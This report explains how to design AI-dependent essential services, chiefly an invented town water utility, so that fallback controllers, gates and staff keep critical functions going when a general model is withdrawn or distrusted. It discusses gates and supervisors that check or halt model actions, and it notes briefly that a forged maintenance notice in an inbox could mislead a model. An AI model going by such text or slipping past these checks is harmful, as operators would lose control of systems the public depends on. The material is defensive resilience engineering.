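# Designing AI-dependent systems that can shed general reasoning and keep essential services running

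## What it means to take a general model out of a running service

A general model is an AI model, usually a large language model, that can reason about many kinds of task instead of performing one fixed function. Utilities, banks, hospitals and armed forces have begun using such models in services that people rely on, and any of these services can lose its model. The provider's servers may go down, a court or ministry may forbid the model, or the staff may stop trusting it and switch it off. Withdrawal means any such loss of the model. Designing for withdrawal means building the service so that people and simpler programs can keep its most important work going without the model.

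Engineers have long planned for the loss of other components, and much of what they know applies to general models. The main difference is that a general model tends to do more jobs at once than a pump or a sensor. A water utility with a broken pump loses some pumping capacity, but one that loses a general model may lose its scheduling, call centre and repair orders all at once, along with any small jobs that staff have given the model since its uses were last listed.

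### A town water utility

In an invented example, a town's pumps lift water from wells into two tanks on a hill, and gravity carries the water down to the taps. Each tank serves half the town and holds about a day's supply when full. The utility uses a general model to schedule the pumps to run when electricity is cheap, answer customers' messages, and write repair orders for the crews.

Each tank also has a programmable logic controller (PLC), which the International Water Association's guide *GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities* (2025) describes as an industrial computer for automating machinery. Its short program starts the pump when the tank is half empty and stops it when the tank is nearly full. As long as the pumps have power, this rule keeps the town supplied with water, though the electricity bill is higher.

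The PLC is the fallback controller, a narrow, well-understood program or device that performs an essential function without the general model. A function is essential if losing it for longer than a stated time causes harm that the operator has decided not to accept. Keeping water in the tanks is essential, but buying electricity at the cheapest hour is not. For each essential function, the operator also sets a minimum service level, the smallest amount or quality that must continue after the model is withdrawn. Suppose the utility decides that the tanks must stay at least a quarter full to leave water for firefighting.

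A gate between the model and the pumps checks the model's proposed actions and passes control to the fallback controller when they are not acceptable. In this example, the gate could be a small program that projects the tank levels under each proposed schedule and rejects any that would take a tank below a third full.

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, divides the gate's work among several components, using the example of an AI agent that looks after the power systems of a vehicle fleet. A planner, often a generative model, proposes actions. An execution gateway checks that each command is well formed and tries it in simulation first, a verifier compares it with rules and known hazards, and a safety supervisor either authorises a reversible action or halts and calls a human. If any check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle. Doing nothing is not enough at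 the water utility, because the town keeps drawing water from the tank. The gate there needs something to hand control to, as in the Simplex architecture from control engineering.

The example is somewhat ahead of current practice. The Water Research Foundation's *Evaluating Scalability, Reproducibility, and Impact of GenAI and Agentic AI* (March 2026), a call for research proposals, described utilities as only starting to pilot agentic AI, which is software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human input. One of its examples was sending maintenance crews to likely flood zones. In an American Water Works Association (AWWA) survey, 56% of respondents expected some benefit from generative AI and 49% had no policy governing AI use. Pump scheduling is the most ambitious of the three jobs. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*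 (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places language models mostly in the business office and narrower predictive models on the plant side. It advises that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for the plant. A trade-press column in Water Online (2026) goes further, discussing agents that read live plant data, plan, and then act through other software or physical systems.

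### Four ways to lose the model

Outages come without warning and usually end within hours. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of AI service failures, mostly from vendors' own status pages. For January 2025 to October 2026, it lists 709 disruptions of between one hour and one day across 17 model vendors, totalling 2,586.5 hours. The average was about 3.6 hours, with 2.8 for Anthropic's 303 disruptions and 5.1 for OpenAI's 175. These averages exclude anything longer than a day, and a disruption listed on a status page may not have cut off every customer. Even so, the typical disruption is shorter than the eight hours or so that a tank one-third full would take to run dry. But the operator cannot count on a disruption being typical, since 95% of the vendors' reports gave no root cause.

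Retirement by the provider, by contrast, comes with a long warning but is permanent. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to that model fail after the retirement date. OpenAI gave notice on 1 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own data, shut down the same day, so a utility that had trained the model on data about its pipe network would lose that work too.

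Notice of a model's retirement helps only if it reaches someone who knows which workflows use the model. The automation service Make warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 after that date would fail when it ran. If an engineer at the utility had built the repair-order workflow on one of those models and then left, the first sign of the retirement might be a crew with no orders. A provider can also close an account or forbid a use, in which case the amount of notice depends on the contract, and there may be none.

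A legal order may allow months for compliance or take effect at once, and nobody at the utility controls when it ends. The order can affect the utility without naming it. CISA and its partners remind operators that vendors based abroad may have to follow foreign governments' directions that go against their customers' interests. Governments also order models removed from their own systems, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

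In the last kind of absence, the operator removes the model because they suspect it is faulty, and it stays out of service until they finish investigating. The operator chooses when to remove it, but the fault may have begun long before. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that draw on several model providers, rates silent failures as the most dangerous. In these, the server returns its normal success code but the content is corrupt. A monitor that only checks whether the model responds would miss these failures. CISA advises operators to set thresholds, such as a drop in the quality of the AI system's output, at which the plant returns to non-AI control.

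Suspicion also differs from the other three in that it extends to the model's earlier output. After an outage, the utility can run this morning's pump schedule until evening, but after a loss of trust that schedule is suspect, along with last week's repair orders and perhaps the answers customers got about boiling their water. The model is also still running, so someone has to cut its access to the pumps. A fallback that replays the model's latest plan would work in an outage but be worthless after a loss of trust. The PLC works in both cases because it acts only on the water level it measures.

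### Five ideas that people confuse

Engineers have several terms for what a system does when part of it fails, and writers on AI often use them interchangeably.

| Term | Meaning | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Stop harmlessly after a fault | A pump loses its pressure reading and shuts down while the tanks supply the town |
| Fail-operational | Keep performing the function after a fault | One of a tank's two level sensors dies and the PLC goes on filling the tank by the other |
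| Graceful degradation | Lose quality in steps | Hourly pump planning gives way to a fixed daily timetable, then to the PLC's start-and-stop rule |
| Failover | Replace a failed component with another that does the same job | One vendor's model goes down and the utility sends the same requests to another vendor's |
| Shedding | Deliberately give up some functions or components so that more important ones continue | The utility stops answering billing questions so that staff can deal with burst pipes |

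The terms can overlap in a single incident. Failover is one way of being fail-operational, and shedding is often how a system degrades gracefully. The most important distinction is between fail-safe and fail-operational, because the same stop can be harmless for one part and harmful for the whole. For example, a pump can fail safe by shutting down, but if that stops the water supply, the shutdown becomes harmful once the tanks are empty.

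Graceful degradation has to be planned across services. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a load spike of under ten minutes overwhelmed a model-serving system that many other services shared. The system's own protective rules kept it running, but the services that depended on it kept calling it. Search results lost 1.11 points on Bing's relevance measure, and their consistency took more than four hours to recover. Each part's rule was sensible on its own, but together the rules put the product in a state that nobody had tested. Microsoft responded by defining and testing six states for each scenario in advance, and moving all the services between them together. The milder measures give a model fewer documents to rank, and one of the most severe skips the model entirely. With this in place, the loss of relevance stayed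 under half a point, even when load ran at more than twice the normal peak. Bing was coping with too much traffic rather than a missing model, but a water utility would have the same problem if its scheduler, phone line and repair desk each responded to a model's withdrawal without coordination.

Failover to a second general model keeps the service running but sheds no general reasoning, so it is the option most easily mistaken for a complete answer. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) is a design for running a solar telescope at a remote station, where a remote language model normally makes the decisions. If the network fails, the design calls for a smaller language model on site to take over, though its developers were still waiting for the hardware to measure how well that works. If the local model fails too, the telescope's original rule-based system takes charge, and after that a human observer. The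 switch to the local model is failover, so general reasoning leaves the system only when the rule-based system takes over.

How much a second model helps depends on why the first is unavailable. It covers an ordinary outage if the switch to it works, but *FailureAtlas* records naive failover schemes that set off cascading storms of repeated requests. It covers a retirement if the utility has tested the replacement on its own pumps. It covers a legal order against one vendor, but not an order against language models in water control. It may not help at all when the utility suspects that the first model has been compromised. If a forged maintenance notice in the utility's inbox misled the first model, the second will read the same inbox. A backup can also fail at the same time as the first model, a concern that the outages of 3 September 2026 raise.

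### The design claim, and an obvious doubt

The claim to test is that general reasoning may improve an essential function, but the function's minimum service level should not require it. The water utility can use the model to save money on every pump run, as long as the PLC alone can keep the tanks above a quarter full.

This advice appears in several fields. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile word game in which a language model writes the hints. The developers treated the model as a "quality enhancer" rather than a "gating dependency". When it fails, players get generic hints from templates and the game stays fully playable. Risvik and colleagues cite similar guidance from Amazon's cloud business, which tells engineers to turn hard dependencies, whose failure stops a service, into soft ones, whose failure only degrades it. For industrial plants, CISA asks for failsafes that return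 any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. These sources all offer advice, and the word game is a very easy test of it because a failure there does little harm.

Average performance is the wrong thing to check the claim against. In *SIGMA* (2026), a traffic-signal controller that uses a language model drops to a narrower configuration whenever the model fails. If the model fails in a fraction p of episodes, the expected performance is

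(1 − p) × J_full + p × J_QW,

where J_full is the performance of the full system and J_QW that of the narrower one. With p at 5%, the average looks almost like the full system. During a withdrawal, p is 1 and drivers get J_QW alone. So the operator has to compare the fallback's own performance with the minimum service level, however rarely the fallback runs. The *SIGMA* simulation also drew each failure independently, whereas a retirement removes the model from every episode after a certain date.

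Wu found something closer to a natural experiment in automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. Arbitrage trades, which exploit price gaps between exchanges, stayed at 99% of normal during the outage hours, a difference that was not statistically significant. People used general models to write the programs, but the programs traded without them. This separation resulted from the speed of trading and didn't have to be planned. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every twelve seconds and successful bots act within milliseconds, so a call to a cloud model, which takes several seconds, would be too slow to use during trading. The water utility has hours between decisions, so it would have to design this separation deliberately.

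The trading result also covers only short absences. Trading programs need continual rewriting as markets change, so losing the model for a year would probably hurt the traders in ways that losing it for an afternoon does not. A fallback is adequate only for a limited time, and a retirement or legal order can easily keep the model out of service for longer.

A system can have the dependence the wrong way round, with the general model as the fallback when narrow programs fail. *Good to Go* (2026) presents a system that watches a language model do a routine task once, records the steps, and from then on replays them without the model. If the recording fails its checks, or the first run times out or throws an error, the task goes back to the language model. If a utility built its pump control this way and then withdrew the model, it could still handle the easy cases but not the hard ones.

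One objection to the claim is that some services may have no adequate narrow substitute. The tank is an easy case because two water levels and a pump switch capture nearly everything that matters. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) worked on small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, they argue that static rules alone cannot capture appropriate behaviour in such settings, since the same reply may support one person and harm another. They address how to keep a model within bounds while it runs, but the problem seems worse when the model is withdrawn, because a fallback controller made of fixed rules would have to do the model's whole job, not just constrain it.

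The water utility has a small version of this problem in its customer messages. A phone menu can take meter readings, but it will do badly with a caller who says the water has smelled faintly of petrol since the roadworks, and that call may be the first sign of contamination. A person could take the call if the utility still employs someone who knows what to ask, but CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when the AI fails. Before choosing a substitute, the utility has to decide whether receiving such reports is an essential function and how many hours it could go without them.

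## Which functions must survive, and what they depend on

A sensible way to start sorting functions is to ask how long each one could stop before someone came to serious harm. If nobody takes a call about petrol in the water, people could fall ill within hours, but a customer with a question about a bill can wait a week.

*Research-Driven Resilience* (Corman, 2026), testimony to the US Congress, describes how a project that helps water systems withstand cyberattacks chose where to begin. Corman's project looked for national functions whose loss would contribute to deaths or public panic within 24 to 48 hours, and narrowed the list to energy, food, healthcare and water. It then ranked food lower because people have stockpiles and substitutes, and the full harm could take weeks or months to appear.

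The operator also has to ask who depends on the service. According to Corman, most hospitals can run for two to four hours without water before they have to close and evacuate patients. In peak summer heat, a hospital without air conditioning may have less than one hour. ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's national cyber security centre, advises operators to identify such critical customers and set a delivery target based on their needs, for example in megawatts or millions of gallons a day. That is harder for water than for power. Acting CISA director Nick Andersen told reporters that an energy utility can choose to supply one customer instead of another, but a water system can't (Cybersecurity Dive). If a town has a hospital, the water utility probably has to keep supplying everyone who shares the hospital's tank.

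### How much, and for how long

Besides a minimum service level, each essential function needs a maximum tolerable outage, which states how long the function can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable. At the water utility, one number follows from the other. Pumping can stop for as long as the tank stays above a quarter full, so the maximum tolerable outage for pumping is

t = (L − L_min) / d,

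where L is the tank's level when pumping stops, L_min is the minimum level, and d is the town's daily demand, all measured in full tanks. The gate allows the model to run a tank down to a third. From there, with a demand of one tank a day, t is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 of a day, or two hours.

The average AI disruption in Wu's registry lasts longer than two hours, so if the pumps waited for the model to come back, the town could use up part of its firefighting reserve. On a hot day, with demand at one and a half tanks, the utility would have only 80 minutes. It could extend the limit to six hours at normal demand by having the gate reject any schedule that takes a tank below half full, but the model would then have less room to delay pumping until electricity is cheap.

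The town of Braham, Minnesota, had far more time to recover when attackers hit its water system in July 2026. Staff noticed that the well feeding the water tower was malfunctioning, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. The tower usually holds two days of drinking water, so residents lost no service, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

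British banks and insurers must set similar limits by law. Since March 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority have required them to identify their "important business services", those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the stability of the firm or the financial system. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the maximum tolerable level of disruption, measured in time and any other relevant units. A bank might decide that card payments can fail for at most four hours and for at most 50,000 customers. The impact tolerance combines a maximum tolerable outage with something close to a minimum service level.

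An impact tolerance applies to the service whatever the cause of the disruption. The bank's four-hour limit is the same whether it loses a data centre or a language model, so it doesn't need to predict why the model will become unavailable. It must still show that it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, which it chooses itself. A bank that tests only a one-day cloud outage will learn little about what happens when a provider permanently retires the model.

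### Deleting the model on paper

Once the operator has a list of functions with both numbers, the next job is to find out which of them would survive a withdrawal. The procedure is simple enough to do on a whiteboard:

1. Write down each function and draw a line to everything it needs, including people, equipment, software, information and supplies.
2. Do the same for each of those things, and mark any that can stand in for one another.
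3. Cross out the general model.
4. Cross out anything that now has an unmet need and no stand-in. Repeat until there is nothing more to cross out.

The functions that must survive should work without the model. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to inventory AI components and the other components that rely on them, which gives operators a starting point for mapping dependencies. For each connection to a vital system, ASD's ACSC also recommends recording the owner, any outside provider, the kind of information that flows through it, and how quickly the operator must restore it.

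When staff at the water utility first cross out the model on their dependency diagram, they lose the pump schedule, the replies to customers and the repair orders. The PLC still fills the tanks, a dispatcher can write repair orders by hand, and someone can answer the phone. The staff find problems when they trace what the PLC, the dispatcher and the phone depend on.

| Essential function | Apparent substitute | Hidden dependency | Repair |
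|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the tanks | The PLC, or a person running the pump by hand | The manual procedure is in a store of scanned files that only the agent can search | Keep a printed copy in each pump house |
| Fix burst pipes | A dispatcher writes the orders | Crews must log in to see the valve maps, and the agent maintains the login service | Give that job to a named employee and print the maps |
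| Disinfect the water | The dosing pump runs without the model | Last spring the agent took over reordering chlorine | Set a stock level at which staff phone the supplier |
| Take contamination reports | An employee answers the phone | The published number connects callers to the model first | Publish a second number that rings in the control room |

None of these dependencies would appear on a diagram of the pump controls. The login service is the hardest to catch because it would keep working at first after the model was withdrawn. Suppose the agent renews the digital certificate that lets the crews' tablets trust the login server, and the current certificate has 40 days left. If the utility tests the system by switching the agent off for an afternoon, everything will work, but in a real withdrawal the crews would be unable to open the valve maps on day 41. To find this kind of dependency,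 the utility has to list everything the agent does on a schedule and check when each task is next due.

Security agencies already warn about cases like the invented ones. ASD's ACSC lists login, certificate, clock and address-lookup services, and document stores that hold configurations, as common links between control systems and office networks. It recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan and periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because a test of only one or a few can miss dependencies. Software licences can also cause problems, because a program kept for emergencies is little use if it has to contact its vendor before it will start. Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, an alert from a law firm, tells operators to look for recovery procedures that depend on a licensing server.

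The fallback controller needs the same scrutiny as the model. The July 2026 attackers targeted PLCs, the devices that would take over the pumps in this example. They changed passwords to lock operators out and altered the controllers' network addresses. FBI and EPA investigators received reports from water utilities in at least seven states, and some of the attacks degraded water operations. CISA warned in an alert that month that the targets included cellular modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed and perhaps never documented. Plymouth, Minnesota, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer pumping stations, disconnected them from the cellular network and switched to manual operation. A utility in that position would want a paper copy of its manual procedure.

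### Billing on day ten

If a water utility ranks its functions by how quickly their failure causes harm, billing falls near the bottom, because a late bill doesn't interrupt the water supply. But billing becomes essential once the utility's money runs low, because customers' payments cover chlorine, electricity and wages.

Suppose the general model prepares all the bills. The utility spends $20,000 a day and has $900,000 in reserve, so it can last 45 days without income. Staff need three weeks to set up billing by spreadsheet, and customers take about two weeks to pay. That leaves 10 days, so the utility has to start work on the substitute by day ten of the withdrawal. The minimum service level is modest, because estimated bills based on last year's use would bring in enough cash.

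Pinero (2026) notes in *What CI Fortify Asks Utilities to Spend* that a utility cut off from outside networks still has to buy chemicals and parts, file laboratory samples with the state and meet its payroll. In healthcare, few people had heard of Change Healthcare, which processes payments for US medical providers, until a ransomware attack on it disrupted cash flow at 94% of hospitals and operations at 74%, according to Corman.

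Losing maintenance planning is worse than losing billing because the utility can't tell when it will run out of time. It can watch its cash balance fall, but a pump that has missed two services may sound normal until it seizes, and replacing heavy equipment can take months. The cautious fallback is to follow the fixed service schedule in the manufacturer's manual. Crews will service some pumps that don't need it, but the utility won't have to guess how long it can go without a plan.

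If the model is unavailable for long enough, almost every function becomes essential, including hiring and software updates, and the label no longer helps the operator decide what to prepare. The operator can avoid this by setting a planning period. Any function whose maximum tolerable outage is shorter than that period needs a fallback ready in advance, and the others can wait. For a permanent retirement, the period should be at least as long as it would take to install and test a replacement for the model. For deliberate isolation during a cyberattack, ASD's ACSC (2025) recommends planning for three months. At this utility, billing's maximum tolerable outage would be well under three months, so billing would need a fallback.

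### Where the agencies would put a general model

The December 2025 guidance uses the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial operator's computers into layers by how close they are to the physical equipment.

| Level | What it contains | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
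| 2 | Control systems and operators' screens for one process | Predictive models that spot early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Monitoring and records for a whole site | Forecasts of maintenance needs and recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant and office data together |

The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions, because they worry that a model can invent a plausible but false reading or answer and an operator may act on it. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, partly because AI systems may respond too slowly.

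Models have improved a great deal since December 2025, which weakens the argument from reliability. The argument from withdrawal is as strong as before, because a provider can retire a model however good it is. The utility would need a substitute for the model in any safety decision even if the model never made a mistake.

Keeping the AI model on the business network doesn't guarantee that the plant can run without it. The agent in the example works at level 4, yet field crews can't log in without it. In 2021, a breach of Colonial Pipeline's office systems led the company to shut down 8,850 km of fuel pipeline as a precaution, and the US east coast had shortages for a week. The Purdue model shows where a component sits, but the operator still needs the dependency map to find out what stops when that component is unavailable.

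In Section 4.2 of the guidance, the agencies ask for failsafe mechanisms that let an AI system fail without disrupting critical operations. They point out that adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the plant to fail. They tell operators to include these in their existing safety and incident procedures, along with how to bypass or replace the AI system. The incident plan should cover both attacks on the AI system and ordinary failures.

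This advice is good but incomplete. The section sets no time limit for setting up the bypass and no minimum level of service, so the operator has to supply both. Without them, a utility could follow the advice with a bypass that takes a week to set up, even though its tank would reach the firefighting reserve in two hours.

### CI Fortify and months without suppliers

CISA set a longer planning period when it launched CI Fortify in May 2026, asking operators of critical infrastructure for plans that allow safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months". TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* describes the two capabilities operators are asked to develop, isolation and recovery. Isolation means deliberately disconnecting from outside parties and running without reliable telecommunications, internet access, vendors or service providers. Recovery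 means restoring compromised systems while still isolated, with manual operation where necessary. CISA's own page also tells operators to assume that in a conflict those outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the control network.

WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026) gives treatment and distribution as examples of the functions water utilities should sustain while disconnected. ASD's ACSC warns that isolation will break business processes and that staff will probably have to do by hand any automated job that crosses the boundary. The July 2026 guide illustrates a five-stage plan with a fictional electricity company. The company first cuts off remote workers, then severs every link between the office and the control systems in the third stage, and completely isolates its vital systems only at the end. If a water utility cut the same links,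 a model on its office network could no longer read the tank levels or send commands to the pumps.

CI Fortify is about cyberattacks and conflict, not AI, but a cloud-hosted model is one of the outside services that an isolated utility would have to do without. Isolation is in most respects a harsher test than withdrawing the model, since the phones may fail as well. But if the office keeps its internet connection during the exercise, the model will go on preparing bills and writing repair orders, and the utility won't learn whether its staff could do either. A model on a server inside the isolated network would also keep working, but it would be no help if the operator had stopped trusting it. The utility therefore needs a separate exercise in which it switches the model off everywhere.

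### Who pays

One objection is that many operators can't afford this. AWWA lists cybersecurity as a growing cost for drinking water utilities that already face $2.1–2.4 trillion in critical needs over 25 years. Small systems are in the worst position. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed out that systems serving fewer than 10,000 people could not apply for a new federal resilience grant, although they make up 90% of the country's systems and serve an estimated 46 million people. The grant was to fund six systems in total. Corman describes utilities where the superintendent is also the groundskeeper and the IT person. CISA has begun pilot assessments to help operators, but layoffs and retirements have reduced staff at the regional offices that support them.

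Pinero replies that the capital cost is lower than utilities fear. Most of the work is listing equipment, mapping dependencies and practising recovery, and a utility with three operators can begin most of it without waiting for a new budget. Pinero is a vice president at BlackBerry, which sells emergency communications, and so has a commercial interest in arguing that the real gap is how staff would reach each other with the phones down. The point about mapping still seems right, though mapping takes hours from people who are already doing three jobs. It is also only part of the cost, because the July guide calls for vital systems to have their own switches, routers and servers, which ASD's ACSC acknowledges takes time and resources.

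Corman proposes looking for cheap engineering fixes. One is a pressure arrestor, which has no network connection and protects pipes from damaging surges even if an attacker controls the valves. One pilot community recently identified five similar fixes. But the project plans to work with only a dozen communities, and a donor helps buy the equipment, so it hasn't yet shown that thousands of other communities could pay for the equipment themselves.

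Preparing for a model's withdrawal should cost much less than preparing for full isolation. The water utility already owns its PLCs, and its phones and suppliers will still be available. Its main expenses are staff time, printing, and an occasional day of running without the model. Corman's rule is that an operator who can't afford to protect an internet connection shouldn't have one. By the same reasoning, a utility that can't afford a fallback for an essential function shouldn't hand that function to a general model.

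### How much depends on general models today

There is little public evidence on how many essential functions would stop if a model disappeared. The December 2025 guidance notes that engineers have used statistical models and machine learning in critical infrastructure for many years. It places language models on the business side, but only in general terms and without a count. The AWWA survey asked water utilities about expected benefits and AI policies, neither of which shows how many essential functions depend on a model.

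Most likely, few water plants need a general model to keep water flowing, and dependence is growing first in office work such as messages, purchasing and records. The hidden dependencies in the example all began as office tasks, so a survey that covered only whether AI controls the pumps would miss them all.

New equipment can also create dependence, because some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. This AI may be a narrow predictive model rather than a general one, but the operator can lose it in many of the same ways. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask whether the product can run on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to require in the contract that the operator controls when its AI features are switched off.

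## Choosing a safe state: spacecraft, aircraft and driverless cars

Once an operator knows which functions must survive, it must decide what condition the system should enter when it loses the model. Engineers call this a safe state, meaning one the system can hold for a stated time without causing unacceptable harm. The time limit matters because few conditions stay safe indefinitely. At the water utility, turning off both pumps is safe for only two hours if the tanks are a third full.

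The safe state for a lathe or a paper shredder is a stop. Stopping is dangerous when something outside the machine depends on its motion or its output. An aircraft can't stop in the air. A car can stop almost anywhere, but it may block an ambulance behind it.

### Safe mode in spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers depend on safe states because a command from Earth can take hours to arrive. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, a spacecraft in a safe state has a stable temperature and orientation and generates more power than it uses. It can receive commands, transmits a signal to Earth, and needs no immediate help from the ground. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, a safe state typically has to last 14 days. This requirement is based on the interval between radio contacts, so that missing one doesn't cause an emergency.

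Safe mode is the routine that puts the spacecraft into this state. On a solar-powered craft, the steps that Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes run roughly as follows:

1. A monitoring program finds a reading outside its limits for long enough to rule out a passing glitch.
2. The main computer cancels the commands it was working through and turns off the science instruments and everything else the craft can do without.
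3. The craft turns so that its panels face the Sun and no part gets too hot or too cold.
4. It switches to a low-gain antenna, whose wide beam can reach Earth without exact pointing, and starts transmitting.
5. It waits for commands.

The last step is controversial, because many satellites could diagnose and fix small problems by themselves. The Air Force Safety Center's *Self Aid in Space* argues that they shouldn't try, because no recovery software can anticipate every contingency and the software may have bugs of its own. But *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (2020) estimates that waiting takes up 4% of normal operating time, and that diagnosis on board could avoid about half of that, or a week a year for each space telescope.

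Losing two weeks a year is acceptable for a telescope. Waiting is also most justified when the fault may be in the software that would carry out the recovery, as it may be when an operator suspects a general model. NASA's handbook advises the same caution with restarts. After each failed restart, the next one should rely on less of the information saved from before the fault, until the computer treats all of it as suspect.

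Spacecraft routinely enter safe mode. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) describe a database of 240 safe-mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, an average of about 11 each. But a badly designed safe mode can destroy the craft. According to NASA's handbook, the agency lost the Lewis satellite in 1997 because the satellite's safe mode had a technical flaw. The operations team had relied on that mode without proof that it worked, and failed to monitor the satellite closely in the first phase of the mission. A utility that has never run its pumps on the PLCs alone takes a similar risk.

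### New Horizons, ten days before Pluto

The New Horizons probe had one chance to photograph Pluto, on 14 July 2015, after more than nine years of flight. It carries a nuclear generator instead of solar panels, so it doesn't need to find the Sun for power in safe mode. *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Fountain, Kusnierkiewicz and colleagues, 2007) describes two safe states. In the first, the probe points its main dish at Earth and exchanges data at about ten bits a second. The second is a last resort for when the ground can't establish communication, perhaps because the probe has lost track of where Earth is. The probe then points its dish at the Sun, because Earth is always close to the Sun in the sky when seen from Pluto's distance, and transmits a tone that means a critical fault has occurred.

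On 4 July 2015, engineers were loading the commands for the flyby into New Horizons' main computer while it compressed earlier observations to free storage. The two jobs together overloaded the processor, so the probe switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and stopped its observations. Controllers lost contact at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 p.m., according to Astronomy's *NASA's New Horizons to return to normal science operations after spacecraft anomaly* (2015). NASA concluded that the cause was a timing flaw in the commands people had sent, and that no hardware or software had failed.

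Recovery was slow because sending a command and receiving a reply took about nine hours. SpaceNews reported that the probe left safe mode on 5 July, but the mission's chief scientist, Alan Stern, delayed observations until 7 July so that the team could focus on preparing for the flyby. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reported that the mission lost 30 of its 496 planned observations, none of which it needed for its main goals.

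The same pause on 14 July would have made the probe miss most of the observations it was sent to make. Engineers had therefore given it a separate encounter state for the closest approach. In that state, a critical fault made the computer reboot and rejoin the planned sequence instead of going to safe mode. Because a reboot took about seven minutes, the team scheduled every top-priority observation twice, at least seven minutes apart, so that one reboot could not prevent both attempts.

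According to Morgan, JPL's general rule is that during a critical event the fault response must complete the event, and the spacecraft's safety comes second. Engineers have to decide this before the event, because with a nine-hour delay nobody on Earth could overrule safe mode in time. A water utility's usual safe state can also be the wrong one at times. For example, a pump might normally shut down if its motor runs hot, but during a large fire it may be better to ruin the motor than to let the hydrants run dry. The utility should decide this before a fire.

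### Remote Agent and the Perseverance drives

In May 1999 NASA let an AI planner called Remote Agent operate Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Controllers gave the planner goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours. It worked out a plan, broke the plan into commands for the ordinary flight software to carry out, and diagnosed faults along the way. A general model might have much the same role today, though Remote Agent was not one in this report's sense, because it searched through hand-written descriptions of one spacecraft.

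*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains how the mission kept the two layers apart. All messages between them passed through a small manager program, which was part of the flight software from launch. Outside the experiment, the manager discarded any message meant for Remote Agent, so the rest of the flight software worked the same way whether or not the planner was running. A single command, from the ground or from the onboard fault protection, could disable the planner completely. The planner could still endanger the spacecraft in two ways, by using too much memory, bandwidth or processor time, or by sending improper commands, and the team tested for both.

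On the second morning, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule because two concurrent parts of the program were each waiting for the other. This deadlock had never occurred on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities. The flight software kept working and the spacecraft stayed healthy. Engineers sent low-level commands to find out more, then stopped the experiment.

The failure left the engine running because the planner had started it and never sent the command to stop. Deep Space 1 was cruising through empty space and was in no apparent danger. On the ground, an action that continues after the model goes offline can do damage. If the water utility's model turned on a pump and then went offline, the tank could overflow unless the PLC could still stop the pump when the tank was nearly full. The fallback must therefore be able to stop whatever the model has started,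 as well as take over the model's work.

Engineers quickly wrote a fix for the deadlock, but mission managers decided not to send it because there had been too little time to test it. They judged the deadlock unlikely to recur in a shorter run and approved a new six-hour experiment for 21 May. During that run, a lost message left Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, but the error was harmless. By the end, the experiment had met all its objectives. Because it was a demonstration over a few days with a team watching, it is better evidence for the separation between the layers than for the planner's reliability. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, called it "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster", and noted that no interplanetary spacecraft had since flown under fully autonomous control.

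JPL used a general model to plan drives on Mars but kept the model on Earth. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later, along routes that Anthropic's model Claude had planned. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, then chose the waypoints (the fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions) and wrote the driving commands.

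People and narrower software still made the other decisions. JPL ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and engineers then reviewed the route. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, they made only minor changes, including one where ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't seen showed sand ripples beside a narrow passage more clearly. On Mars, the rover's AutoNav program can steer around obstacles between waypoints.

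If JPL lost access to Claude, the rover could stay parked until human planners drew the next route, as they have done for 28 years, though they would need to stay in practice. The engineers estimate that Claude halves route-planning time, so the main loss would be fewer drives. Claude is easy to withdraw here because a parked rover doesn't obstruct anyone.

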